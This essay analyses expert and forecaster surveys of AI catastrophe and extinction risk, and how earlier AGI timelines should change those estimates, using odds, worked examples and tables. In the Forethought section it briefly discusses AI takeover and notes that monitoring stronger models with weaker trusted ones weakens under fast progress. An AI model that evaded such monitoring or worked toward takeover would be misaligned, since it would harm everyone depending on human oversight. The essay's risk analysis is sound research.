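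The 9.7% in the Cybernews poll measures something different from the 9% in the 2023 ESPAI round, which was the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. The Cybernews figure is the share of people who chose the worst answer. The ESPAI figure averages the probabilities that all respondents gave, including the many who thought a good outcome more likely. If every researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 9% chance, ESPAI's mean would be 9%, but the share choosing "extremely negative" in a poll like Cybernews's could well be zero.

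Asking different people the same question can change the answer far more than a few years of AI progress. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a version of ESPAI's general question. Before the event began, their mean answer was 50.5% and their median was in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% in ESPAI's 2023 round. The surveys were more than two years apart, and the Harvard version added a remark about AI development being "unimpeded" and offered bands instead of a blank to fill in. But the main reason for the gap is surely that people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI and extinction are likely to be worried about it already. Treating the two surveys as a series would wrongly suggest that the median had risen about tenfold.

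### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In June 2026, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, including AI researchers, policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030, assuming business as usual. This looks like a large jump from ESPAI's 5% or 10% with no deadline, or LEAP's 0.3% by 2030.

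Most of the difference comes from what counts as a catastrophe. The study's threshold is more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and IDM adds that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also qualified. A million deaths is about 0.01% of the world's population, while LEAP's threshold is more than 10%. The financial threshold is even further from extinction. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. At that rate, losses reported to the FBI alone would reach $100 billion in less than five years.

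LEAP's results show how much estimates depend on the threshold for catastrophe. In the same survey wave, the median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage, but gave 2% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and 0.88%. The same people could therefore be quoted as thinking an AI disaster either probable or very unlikely.

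The two studies can also be compared at roughly the same level of harm. LEAP's experts gave a one in four chance that such a smaller disaster, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. Multiplying their 62% estimate for 2050 by a quarter gives about 15% by 2031, which is not far from the Delphi study's "more than 10%" by 2030 for a single risk. This suggests that the Delphi panel's alarm may be due more to the question it was asked than to unusually pessimistic experts. The comparison is loose, since LEAP's figure covers all AI-caused events together and has a threshold of only 50 deaths, compared with a million in the Delphi study.

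The Delphi figures can't be combined into one overall probability either. If the 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). But they are clearly not independent, since a cyberattack that used AI-written deception, for example, could count under several headings. The overall probability implied by the experts' answers could be anywhere from a little over 10% to near certainty.

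The method is another obstacle. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the others reasoned and then revise their answers. This study's three rounds all took place in late 2025, so they show how the panel's views changed through discussion rather than a trend over time. ESPAI's respondents answer once and don't see anyone else's reasoning.

The experts gave a second set of estimates, assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. These estimates were lower for every risk, but five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and concentration of power. Two of these, environmental harm and inequality, would not normally count as routes to human extinction. Repeating the study with the same wording could therefore show how concern about large-scale harm changes, but the results couldn't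 be added to a series of extinction estimates.

These estimates are easily confused, as in *Will AI End Humanity?*, an article by the news channel NDTV. It reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, sees a 10% chance of AI killing all humans, potentially within a decade. It then presents the Delphi study as less alarming, saying that experts saw "a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm within five years. The study's result was more than 10% for each of 18 separate risks, so the article understates it and also compares it with an estimate of a different outcome, human extinction.

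### Individual warnings in 2026

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability. The same month, Evan Hubinger publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) identifies Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment.

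Hubinger's estimate stands out as high mainly because its deadline is so short. ESPAI's general question in December 2024 set no deadline, and the median answer was 10%, with a quarter of the researchers answering 25% or more. Hubinger's estimate runs only to about 2036 and covers only extinction, not permanent loss of power. LEAP's median expert gave a 2% chance by 2050 of a disaster that most of humanity could survive. Even a small change to the deadline matters at this level, and reporters have sometimes got it wrong. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* gives the deadline for humanity being wiped out as "this decade", which would leave about four years, while the article itself correctly gives it as "within the next decade".

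By November 2026 the warnings had become more urgent. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes three prominent figures. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, now expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow a government. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation group METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. None of the three gave a probability of catastrophe in those remarks.

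These statements are good evidence that some well-informed people became more frightened during 2026, and Mother Jones reports that a few former sceptics were partly persuaded. But we can't tell from them how far a wider group moved. Reporters choose striking quotations, so a sample of them will overstate how alarmed the field is. The people quoted also come from what the magazine calls a small world, where many hear the same arguments from each other, so their views are not independent. Even in that group, most expect the extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months, according to the magazine.

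Yet the AI Impacts survey probably includes too few staff from the leading AI companies, so it may miss people such as Hubinger, who see unreleased systems before academics do. If company researchers became much more worried in 2026 while academics did not, the survey's median might barely change. To find out whether company researchers had become more worried, someone would have to ask a random sample of company staff the same question, with the same deadline, more than once.

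## How far should risk estimates have moved if only the date changed?

If researchers had changed their minds only about when AGI will arrive, most of the best-known catastrophe estimates should have risen by at most about a third, and some shouldn't have moved at all. Only estimates of catastrophe by a near date could have risen severalfold, and hardly anyone has collected those more than once.

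### From dates to risk

The chance of a catastrophe by a given deadline depends on when AGI might arrive and on how dangerous it would be if it arrived then. Let aₜ be the chance that AGI arrives in year t, and let cₜ be the conditional risk if it does. The chance of a catastrophe by the deadline T is then

R(T) = the sum of aₜ × cₜ over every year t up to T

A forecaster might give AGI a 20% chance of arriving in the 2030s and a 30% chance of arriving in the 2040s. She might put the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it arrives in the 2030s and 5% if it arrives in the 2040s. If she rules out an earlier arrival, her estimate of catastrophe risk by the end of 2049 is 0.20 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 3.5%.

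If the conditional risk c is the same for every year, the formula becomes R(T) = c × F(T), where F(T) is the chance that AGI arrives by the deadline T.

The formula leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI, as do some forecasters. Hadshar quotes an XPT team's argument that a catastrophe on the scale in question would probably require AGI, not the AI of 2022, and that doubts about reaching AGI with current methods were therefore a reason for a lower risk estimate.

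The formula's bigger simplification is to assume that harm follows soon after AGI arrives. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance within 30 years. If only vastly superhuman AI is dangerous, the harm could come decades after HLMI. With a 30-year delay, the risk by 2100 would depend on the chance of AGI by 2070. The estimate could then rise more, because forecasters are less sure of AGI by 2070 than by 2100.

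The XPT's superforecasters don't seem to have assumed a 20-year delay between AGI and catastrophe. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance of AGI by 2030 and a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. With a 20-year delay, only AGI that arrived by 2030 could cause a catastrophe by 2050, so the risk of catastrophe given AGI would have to be 73%. Without a delay, their figures for 2100 imply a conditional risk of about 3%.

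A hypothetical forecaster keeps her estimate of conditional risk at 6%. She has always been sure that AGI will arrive eventually, but comes to expect it much sooner.

| Deadline | Chance of AGI, before and after | Risk, before and after | Risk multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% to 45% | 0.6% to 2.7% | 4.5 |
| 2100 | 75% to 90% | 4.5% to 5.4% | 1.2 |
| None | 100% to 100% | 6% to 6% | 1 |

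The same change in her AGI date multiplies one risk estimate by 4.5 and leaves another unchanged. The last row would be different if she had once doubted that AGI would ever arrive. If she had gone from thinking it 80% likely to being certain, her risk estimate would have risen from 4.8% to 6%, but she would then have changed her mind about whether AGI is coming as well as when.

An estimate with a fixed deadline also falls as the deadline gets closer. Suppose she gives a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, including 2% for the first three years. If those years pass without AGI, her estimate of that chance falls to 8.2% (8 divided by 98), and her risk estimate falls from 0.6% to about 0.5%. If her risk estimate for 2035 stays level over those three years, something else must have pushed it up a little.

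### How much room does each question leave?

The probability of AGI by a deadline T can't exceed 100%, so if the risk of catastrophe given AGI stays fixed, an earlier AGI date can multiply a risk estimate by at most 1/F(T), where F(T) is the original probability of AGI by T. The table shows this limit for the actual questions, using the probability of AGI or HLMI from the first round that has one.

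| Risk estimate (median) | Chance of AGI by the deadline | Most that dates alone could multiply it by | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, "extremely bad" impact of HLMI | 100%, because the question assumes HLMI | 1 | 5% to 5%, 2016 to 2023 |
| ESPAI, extinction or similar, general | no deadline | 1 | 5% to 10%, 2022 to 2024 |
| ESPAI, extinction or similar, within 100 years | just over 80% | 1.25 | 5% in 2023, no later figure |
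| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 75% | 1.3 | 2.13% to 2.4%, 2022 to 2026 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 20.5% | 4.9 | 0.73% to 0.88%, 2022 to 2026 |
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 1% | 100 | 0.01% to 0.1%, 2022 to 2026 |

The superforecasters' AGI probabilities are the XPT medians that Hadshar reports for the question of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. The ESPAI figure comes from Adamczewski's table, where the 2023 HLMI curve reaches 80% in 2110, 13 years before the 100-year deadline.

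ESPAI's median on extinction didn't move between 2022 and 2023, although its HLMI date did. This is the result that most often puzzles people, and it is what the formula predicts for researchers who changed their minds only about the date. The formula also predicts that their 5% on "extremely bad" outcomes would stay the same.

The rise to 10% in December 2024 is harder to explain by a change in dates. Some researchers may have become convinced that HLMI will eventually arrive, but the 2023 curve already reached 80%, so their change of mind could have raised the estimate by a quarter at most, from 5% to about 6%. The smaller rise in the mean is within that limit.

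Changes in dates could raise ESPAI's 100-year risk estimate further if the relevant event were full automation of labour rather than HLMI. The 2023 forecast gave full automation only a little over a 50% chance by 2123, so dates alone could almost double the estimate. But respondents probably had something closer to HLMI in mind. In 2023 the mean estimate of extinction risk was 14.4% within 100 years and 16.2% with no deadline, so about 89% of the total risk fell within the century. That share is close to the forecast chance of HLMI by then and far above the chance of full automation. Respondents may instead have paid little attention to the deadline, since different people answered the two questions and the gap between the means is small enough to be chance.

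The limits for superforecasters also depend on what counts as AGI. According to Hadshar, the median XPT superforecaster gave only a 2.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2100. If a catastrophe required AI powerful enough to cause such growth, the estimate for 2100 could in principle rise 36-fold. But their 2.13% risk estimate would then imply that about three quarters of futures with such growth end in catastrophe. It seems much more likely that superforecasters expected most of the danger to come from less powerful AI.

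### Did estimates with near deadlines rise most?

If earlier AGI dates raised risk estimates, the estimates with the nearest deadlines should have risen by the largest factor. ESPAI can't show whether this happened, because its only deadline is a century away. The Delphi study that IDM describes used a 2030 deadline, but it can't show a trend. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports a figure with a ten-year deadline, but that figure is one person's estimate, and there is no earlier one to compare it with.

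That leaves the superforecasters in the XPT in 2022 and LEAP in 2026, who gave estimates for the same three deadlines. As predicted, their risk estimates rose more for nearer deadlines, by a factor of 10 for 2030, 1.2 for 2050 and 1.1 for 2100. This supports the prediction only weakly, because there are just two readings and the probabilities for 2030 are tiny.

If the risk of catastrophe given AGI stayed the same, the reported rise in risk by 2100 would fit a modest increase in the chance of AGI this century, from 75% to 84%. For 2030, the chance of AGI would have to rise from 1% to 10%.

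The result for 2050 depends on which AGI question one uses. LEAP's superforecasters put AGI at 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. If they gave it the same 75% chance of arriving this century as the XPT's superforecasters did, their overall chance of AGI by 2047 was about 37%. The XPT figure for 2050 was 20.5%, so the risk should have risen by a factor of at least 1.8, from 0.73% to 1.3%, but the reported figure was only 0.88%.

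The XPT also asked when one system would pass four tests. The superforecasters gave a 5% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2060, which implies 32% by 2050 if the probability rises in a straight line. Starting from 32%, the predicted risk is about 0.85%, almost exactly what LEAP found. The Bostrom question is probably the better match for LEAP, since both depend on somebody declaring that AGI exists. But because the shortfall disappears when the definition changes, it is poor evidence that superforecasters failed to connect dates with risk.

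ESPAI did not include a near deadline for extinction, but we can estimate how much the answers should have moved if it had. Grace and colleagues report that the 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060. A straight line between the two gives about 27% by 2042, while the December 2024 forecast gave 50% by that year. A researcher who put extinction by 2042 at 2% in 2022 and kept the conditional risk fixed should therefore have put it at nearly 4% by the end of 2024. This increase is much smaller than the 4.5-fold increase in the invented example because the 2022 forecast already gave HLMI a fairly high chance of arriving by the 2040s.

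Even if researchers' estimates of the risk by a fixed year had stayed flat, that wouldn't prove they had ignored the earlier dates. Grace and colleagues found that the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%. Meanwhile, the chance of HLMI by 2047 rose from about 33% to 50%. Multiplying the mean probability by the chance of HLMI gives a risk by 2047 of about 4.6% in 2022 and 4.5% in 2023. The drop in the risk assuming HLMI arrives could therefore have cancelled out the effect of the earlier date almost completely.

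Conditional risk may not have dropped that much. A fall of more than a third should have lowered the mean on the general extinction question, but that mean rose slightly over the same period, from 15.7% to 16.2%. However, the 2022 mean comes from only 149 people, while 559 answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes.

### Why a group's median may not follow the formula

The formula describes one person's beliefs. A group's median can behave differently, even if every member follows the formula exactly. Take three researchers thinking about the period up to 2050:

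| Researcher | Chance of AGI | Conditional risk | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| B | 50% | 6% | 3% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 18% |

The median chance of AGI is 50% and the median risk is 3%. If A raises her estimate of the chance of AGI to 80% and nobody else changes theirs, the median chance of AGI also rises to 80%. A's own risk quadruples, but only to 0.8%, so the median risk stays at 3%. The mean risk rises only from 7.1% to 7.3%.

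A survey could easily show AGI dates moving more than risk estimates if the people who brought their dates forward after 2022 were mostly those who had never thought AGI very dangerous. If worried researchers already expected AGI soon, these people had the most room to move their dates. Testing this would require date and risk estimates from the same respondents in two rounds, but ESPAI draws a new sample each time.

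### Comparing years with percentages

The claim that dates moved more than risk also compares two different units. The HLMI date moved about 18 years between 2022 and the end of 2024, and the median estimate of extinction risk moved five percentage points. To tell which change is bigger, we have to express both as changes in probability. We can do this for the date by picking a fixed year and checking how much the estimated chance of HLMI by that year changed.

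Percentage points are a poor measure of change, because a five-point change means much more near zero than near 50%. Adamczewski makes the same objection to AI Impacts' curve fitting, which treats a five-point error at 99% as no worse than one at 50%. He prefers a measure that gives more weight to errors near the extremes.

A common solution is to compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and 10% is 1 to 9, so going from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds by 2.1. Going from 32% to 50% also multiplies them by 2.1, so the two changes are the same size on a scale that uses the logarithm of the odds (log-odds). This scale suits measuring changes in belief because a given piece of evidence multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever they start. For example, evidence that is twice as likely if a claim is true as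 if it is false doubles the odds.

For ESPAI, this means comparing the chance of HLMI by the same calendar year on each round's curve. The raw answers can't be used because respondents who give probabilities for set periods are answering about different calendar years in each round, as Adamczewski points out. The 2022 curve passes through 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. The 2023 curve passes through 10% in 2027, 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047. For December 2024, Portfolio gives only the 50% date, 2042. The table uses linear interpolation for the missing values, so they could be off by several percentage points.

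| Period | Chance of HLMI by a fixed year | Mean, general extinction question | Median, general extinction question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 | by 2047: 33% to 50% (odds × 2.0) | 15.7% to 16.2% (odds × 1.04) | 5% to 5% (odds × 1) |
| 2023 to December 2024 | by 2042: 41% to 50% (odds × 1.5) | 16.2% to 18.3% (odds × 1.2) | 5% to 10% (odds × 2.1) |
| 2022 to December 2024 | by 2042: 27% to 50% (odds × 2.7) | 15.7% to 18.3% (odds × 1.2) | 5% to 10% (odds × 2.1) |

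From 2022 to 2023, the forecast for HLMI clearly moved more than either measure of risk. This holds whichever target year is used, though the size of the difference varies. The chance of HLMI by 2029 rose from 10% to about 15%, which multiplies the odds by 1.6. The chance by 2060 rose from 50% to about 56%, which multiplies them by 1.3, still well above 1.04.

Between the last two rounds, in 2023 and December 2024, the median risk estimate moved more than the median HLMI forecast. Judging by these medians alone, researchers changed their minds more about the danger than about the date.

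But the mean is the fairer comparison, because the HLMI curve is also an average of every respondent's probabilities. The HLMI forecast moved more than the mean risk estimate in both periods, though only narrowly in the second. But if the 2023 curve bends sharply between 2031 and 2047, the chance of HLMI by 2042 could already have been about 47%. In that case, the odds would have risen by a factor of only 1.1, slightly less than the mean risk did.

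The upper quartile also suggests that the jump in the median exaggerates the change. In 2023, the middle half of answers to the general question spanned 19 percentage points. The lower quartile must have been between 0% and the 5% median, so the upper quartile was between 19% and 24%. Hanania gives an upper quartile of 25% for December 2024, so the odds at that quartile rose by a factor of 1.4 at most.

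Over the whole period, the HLMI forecast moved slightly more than the median risk estimate and much more than the mean. The comparison with the mean holds despite the small 2022 sample. Even if the true mean in 2022 had been 12%, nearly four points lower than reported, the odds of catastrophe would have risen by a factor of 1.6 by the end of 2024, while the odds of HLMI by 2042 rose by a factor of about 2.7.

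But the log-odds scale is biased towards this result. The invented forecaster has a conditional risk of 6%, so if her chance of AGI by some deadline goes from 33% to 50%, her risk of catastrophe goes from 2% to 3%. Her odds of AGI double, while her odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of only 1.5, even though she has carried the whole change through to her risk estimate. The difference is much larger at higher probabilities. Going from 90% to 99% for AGI multiplies those odds by 11 but raises her risk only from 5.4% to 5.9%.

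## Do forecasters think earlier AGI is more dangerous?

Most forecasters who have answered this question directly think earlier AGI is more dangerous, but for many of them the difference is modest. If they came to expect AGI about 17 years sooner, their overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe would typically rise by between a tenth and a half. Experts on the LEAP panel link danger to speed more strongly. Their median estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high if AI advances rapidly before 2030 as if it advances slowly.

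The calculations so far assume that the risk of catastrophe, given AGI, is the same whenever AGI arrives. If earlier AGI is more dangerous, forecasters who now expect it sooner should raise their estimates of catastrophe, even on questions with no deadline. Researchers might still give the same answer if they judge the danger without much regard to the date.

### Why the date might matter

The simplest argument that earlier AGI is more dangerous is that it would leave less time to prepare. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, a 2022 course project, assumes that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. It also assumes that each further year of alignment research lowers that risk by about one percentage point. The project acknowledges that both numbers are guesses.

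On these assumptions, superintelligence would carry a 12% risk if it arrived in 2060 and a 30% risk if it arrived in 2042. ESPAI's date for HLMI moved about 18 years earlier between 2022 and the end of 2024, yet the mean answer on extinction rose by less than three percentage points. Either most researchers think an extra year of preparation lowers the risk by much less than a point, or they didn't adjust their risk estimate for the new date.

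A second argument is that AI would improve faster after an early arrival. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip production. Software is the quickest to improve and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would come mostly from software improvements. Also, if improvements are hard to find, AGI comes later and progress after it is slower.

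Fast progress makes safety harder because many current plans rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor stronger ones and help train them, which works less well if capabilities jump. It also gives governments less time to respond. Forethought expects the chance of avoiding an AI takeover to be higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and higher still in the 2045 one, but describes the note as rough.

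Racing between developers is a third reason for concern. Building a system that works is easier than building one that is also aligned, so *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* warns that the least careful developer may finish first. But a race would make AGI both earlier and more dangerous, so in this case an early date would indicate danger without causing it.

Earlier AGI could also be safer, because less spare computing power would have built up by the time it arrived. The same project lists a "hardware overhang" among the things that could raise the risk. In an overhang, computing power builds up before there is software to exploit it, so whoever finds the right method could immediately run it on a huge scale. The argument is strongest when a ban on AI development delays AGI but lets chips keep getting cheaper.

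Forethought is most convinced by the argument that AGI is more likely to come from today's methods if it arrives sooner, and that these methods may be unusually safe. Developers now train models on human text first, which gives the models a good grasp of human values. A system that had learned from scratch by winning strategy games would lack that grasp.

Earlier AGI might also involve fewer contenders, which could make it easier to agree on a slowdown. In Forethought's 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American labs very probably builds AGI first, while by 2045 China and the United States are about equally likely to lead. But the note uses this point mainly to discuss who would control the future, so it is only indirect evidence about the risk of losing control of AI.

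Finally, delay leaves people exposed to other dangers, such as engineered plagues, without help from a well-aligned superintelligence. The 2022 project concludes that delay is worthwhile only if these other risks add less than about one percentage point a year. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic this century, which is only about 0.03 points a year. This argument is about total risk, so someone could want AGI sooner because of it and still think that AI itself would be more dangerous if it came sooner.

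Most people who have compared the arguments find those about preparation and speed more convincing. But the opposing arguments are good enough that a researcher could reasonably expect the date to make only a small difference to the risk.

### A forum thread from 2022

elifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The username belongs to Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later worked with Daniel Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*. His own answers were 65%, 60%, 55%, 50% and 45%, from the earliest period to the latest. He gave AGI a 1%, 8%, 28%, 25% and 38% chance of arriving in those periods, so his overall risk was

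0.01 × 65% + 0.08 × 60% + 0.28 × 55% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.38 × 45% = 50.45%

These weights put his AGI date at about 2050. Suppose he later expected AGI much sooner and changed the weights to 0%, 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. His AGI date would move 17 years earlier, to about 2033, which is close to the shift in ESPAI after 2022. His overall risk would rise only to 55.25%. Because that risk is a weighted average of his five answers, no change in his dates could take it below 45% or above 65%.

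Lifland explained why he didn't expect the date to matter more. He put the chance that things go well at roughly 50% and divided it among three scenarios. In the first, which he gave 10 percentage points, alignment turns out not to be very hard, so the date makes little difference. In the second, which he gave 20 points, researchers solve alignment through hard technical work without much help from governments. Extra years would help most in this scenario because the field would have time to grow. In the third, which he gave the remaining 20 points, technical work is combined with coordination to slow AI down. He wasn't sure more time would help there, since the companies or countries in the lead might by then care less about alignment.

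About 40 other people answered for most of the periods, including Kokotajlo and Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI. Metaculus then asked its users the same question in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The last two rows of the table apply Lifland's original weights and the invented ones to everybody's answers.

| AGI arrives | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Grace | Thread median | Metaculus |
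|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 95% | no answer | 87% | 50% |
| 2025 to 2029 | 60% | 90% | 12% | 75% | 50% |
| 2030 to 2039 | 55% | 75% | 11% | 65% | 28% |
| 2040 to 2059 | 50% | 50% | 8% | 46% | 16% |
| 2060 or later | 45% | 50% | 4% | 34% | 15% |
| Total if the AGI date is about 2050 | 50% | 61% | 8% | 49% | 22% |
| Total if the AGI date is about 2033 | 55% | 75% | 10% | 63% | 34% |

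The totals aren't these people's own overall estimates, because they had different AGI dates. Grace's totals assume 12% for the period she skipped, which has a weight of at most 1%. A couple of people seem to have voted twice, but counting them once changes no median by more than three points. Metaculus' last period stops at the end of 2099, and its figures may come from only a few users.

The thread is strong evidence that forecasters see a connection between date and danger. Of the 34 people who answered for both the earliest and the latest period, 32 gave a lower risk for the latest. The effect of the earlier dates on total risk varied a lot. One person's total would nearly double, from 20% to 36%. Another's would fall from 32% to 22%, because that person thought AGI after 2060 more dangerous than AGI in the 2020s.

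The respondents chose to answer a question about AI catastrophe on a forum where many readers already worry about it, and the thread didn't define AGI. Their probabilities are therefore weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, but the relative change is more useful. The earlier date multiplies the total probability of catastrophe by about 1.3 for the thread median and 1.5 for Metaculus. The same change would move a researcher from 5% to between 6% and 8%, which is a meaningful increase but still well below the 10% median in ESPAI's December 2024 round.

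Answers in the thread may understate the effect of changing one's mind about the date. One commenter, who expected AGI soon, was surprised by how high their own answers for the later periods were. When they imagined AGI arriving in 2042, they thought partly of ordinary slow progress and partly of stranger futures, such as one where an AI accident in 2025 leads to a 15-year ban, which ends when North Korea builds AGI with cheap and plentiful hardware. Someone who had always expected AGI in the 2040s would mostly imagine slow progress. The commenter thought that with such a person's dates, their own overall estimate would be below 50%.

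The ESPAI data don't show this effect. If researchers thought an earlier HLMI was more dangerous, they should have given "extremely bad" outcomes a higher probability in 2023, when their HLMI forecasts moved earlier. Instead, the median didn't change and the mean fell. Either most researchers don't connect earlier HLMI with greater danger the way the forum's readers did, or they had other reasons to think HLMI less dangerous than before.

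### Slow and rapid progress in LEAP

LEAP provides the closest evidence from a panel recruited for its expertise. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely AI was to directly kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They gave one estimate assuming slow progress, with AI still only an assistant in 2030, and another assuming rapid progress, with AI at least as good as the best humans by then. The middle column repeats their estimates without either assumption, as reported by Insider.gr.

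| Median expert's estimate of catastrophe | Slow progress by 2030 | No assumption | Rapid progress by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

When experts assumed rapid AI progress, their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were two to three times as high as when they assumed nothing about its pace, and at least five times as high as when they assumed slow progress. Part of this gap would exist even if they didn't think earlier AGI was more dangerous. AI reaches the level of the best humans by 2030 in the rapid scenario but might not do so this century in the slow one, which leaves it less chance to cause a catastrophe in that period.

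That can't explain the whole gap. If AGI were equally dangerous in both scenarios, a risk of 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one would mean that AGI had only about a one in five chance of arriving by 2100 after a slow start. But in the Forecasting Research Institute's previous survey wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Even if a slow start cut this to 50%, the risk if AGI arrives would be 4% (2% divided by 0.5), less than half the 10% in the rapid scenario. The median expert therefore seems to think AGI is at least twice as dangerous if it comes quickly. This calculation is rough because the medians may come from different people and the rapid scenario demands more of AI than LEAP's definition of AGI does.

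In their written answers, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would be severe enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

The same experts thought rapid progress would make other things worse, though by smaller factors. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $70 billion in 2031 with rapid progress and $46 billion with slow progress. They expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at about two through 2040, but gave a roughly 25% chance of at least four if progress is rapid.

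LEAP's answers give little support to the argument that fast AI progress would protect people from other disasters. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI, which leaves five points for other causes. With slow progress, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and attributed about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. That implies a total of around 7%, which again leaves about five points for other causes.

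An expert's overall estimate can change little when she raises her probability of rapid progress, even if she thinks the risk is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. For example, she might put the risk by 2100 at 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, and ignore anything in between. If she doubles her probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, her overall estimate rises from 3.6% to 5.2%. It is hard to say how far LEAP's experts have changed their probability of rapid progress, because the 23% that the Forecasting Research Institute published for the rapid scenario in 2025 wasn't a probability.

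LEAP's scenarios also combine an early date with fast progress, but AGI could arrive in 2060 after a sudden breakthrough, with as little warning as in the rapid scenario. Experts who fear the speed of change more than the date would give the answers that LEAP received, but they would have less reason to raise their estimates of catastrophe just because AGI seemed closer.

### Do people with earlier dates give higher risks?

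Some groups of forecasters combine early AGI dates with high estimates of risk. AI Impacts found this pattern among researchers with a first degree from Asia in ESPAI's 2023 round. It also appears among people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk gave a median AGI date of 2033 and a median risk of 25%. ESPAI's figures from December 2024 were 2042 and 10%.

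The safety leaders' questions differed from ESPAI's. They defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The risk question was about human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 and did not mention AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The high figures are also unsurprising because people who expect AGI to be distant or safe are unlikely to become leaders in AI safety.

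Within the group, people who gave earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25, where 0 is no relationship and −1 a perfect one). Differences in dates account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates, and with 59 people the correlation falls just short of statistical significance. People who agreed on the date to within a few years could still disagree widely about the risk. The middle half of the AGI dates ran from 2031 to 2036, while the middle half of the risk estimates ran from 14% to 50%.

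The 2100 deadline can't explain much of this correlation. Nobody in the group had an AGI date later than 2045, so nearly all must have thought AGI very likely by 2100. If the link is real, respondents with earlier dates probably thought AGI more dangerous once it arrived. Those with earlier dates were also more likely to want extra resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, while those with dates after 2032 leaned towards spending less on it.

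In LEAP, superforecasters expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did, in 2047 compared with 2050, but they gave a 2.4% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, about half of the experts' 5%. Groups can differ widely in their view of AI's dangers for reasons that have nothing to do with timing. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, for instance, the worried participants gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%.

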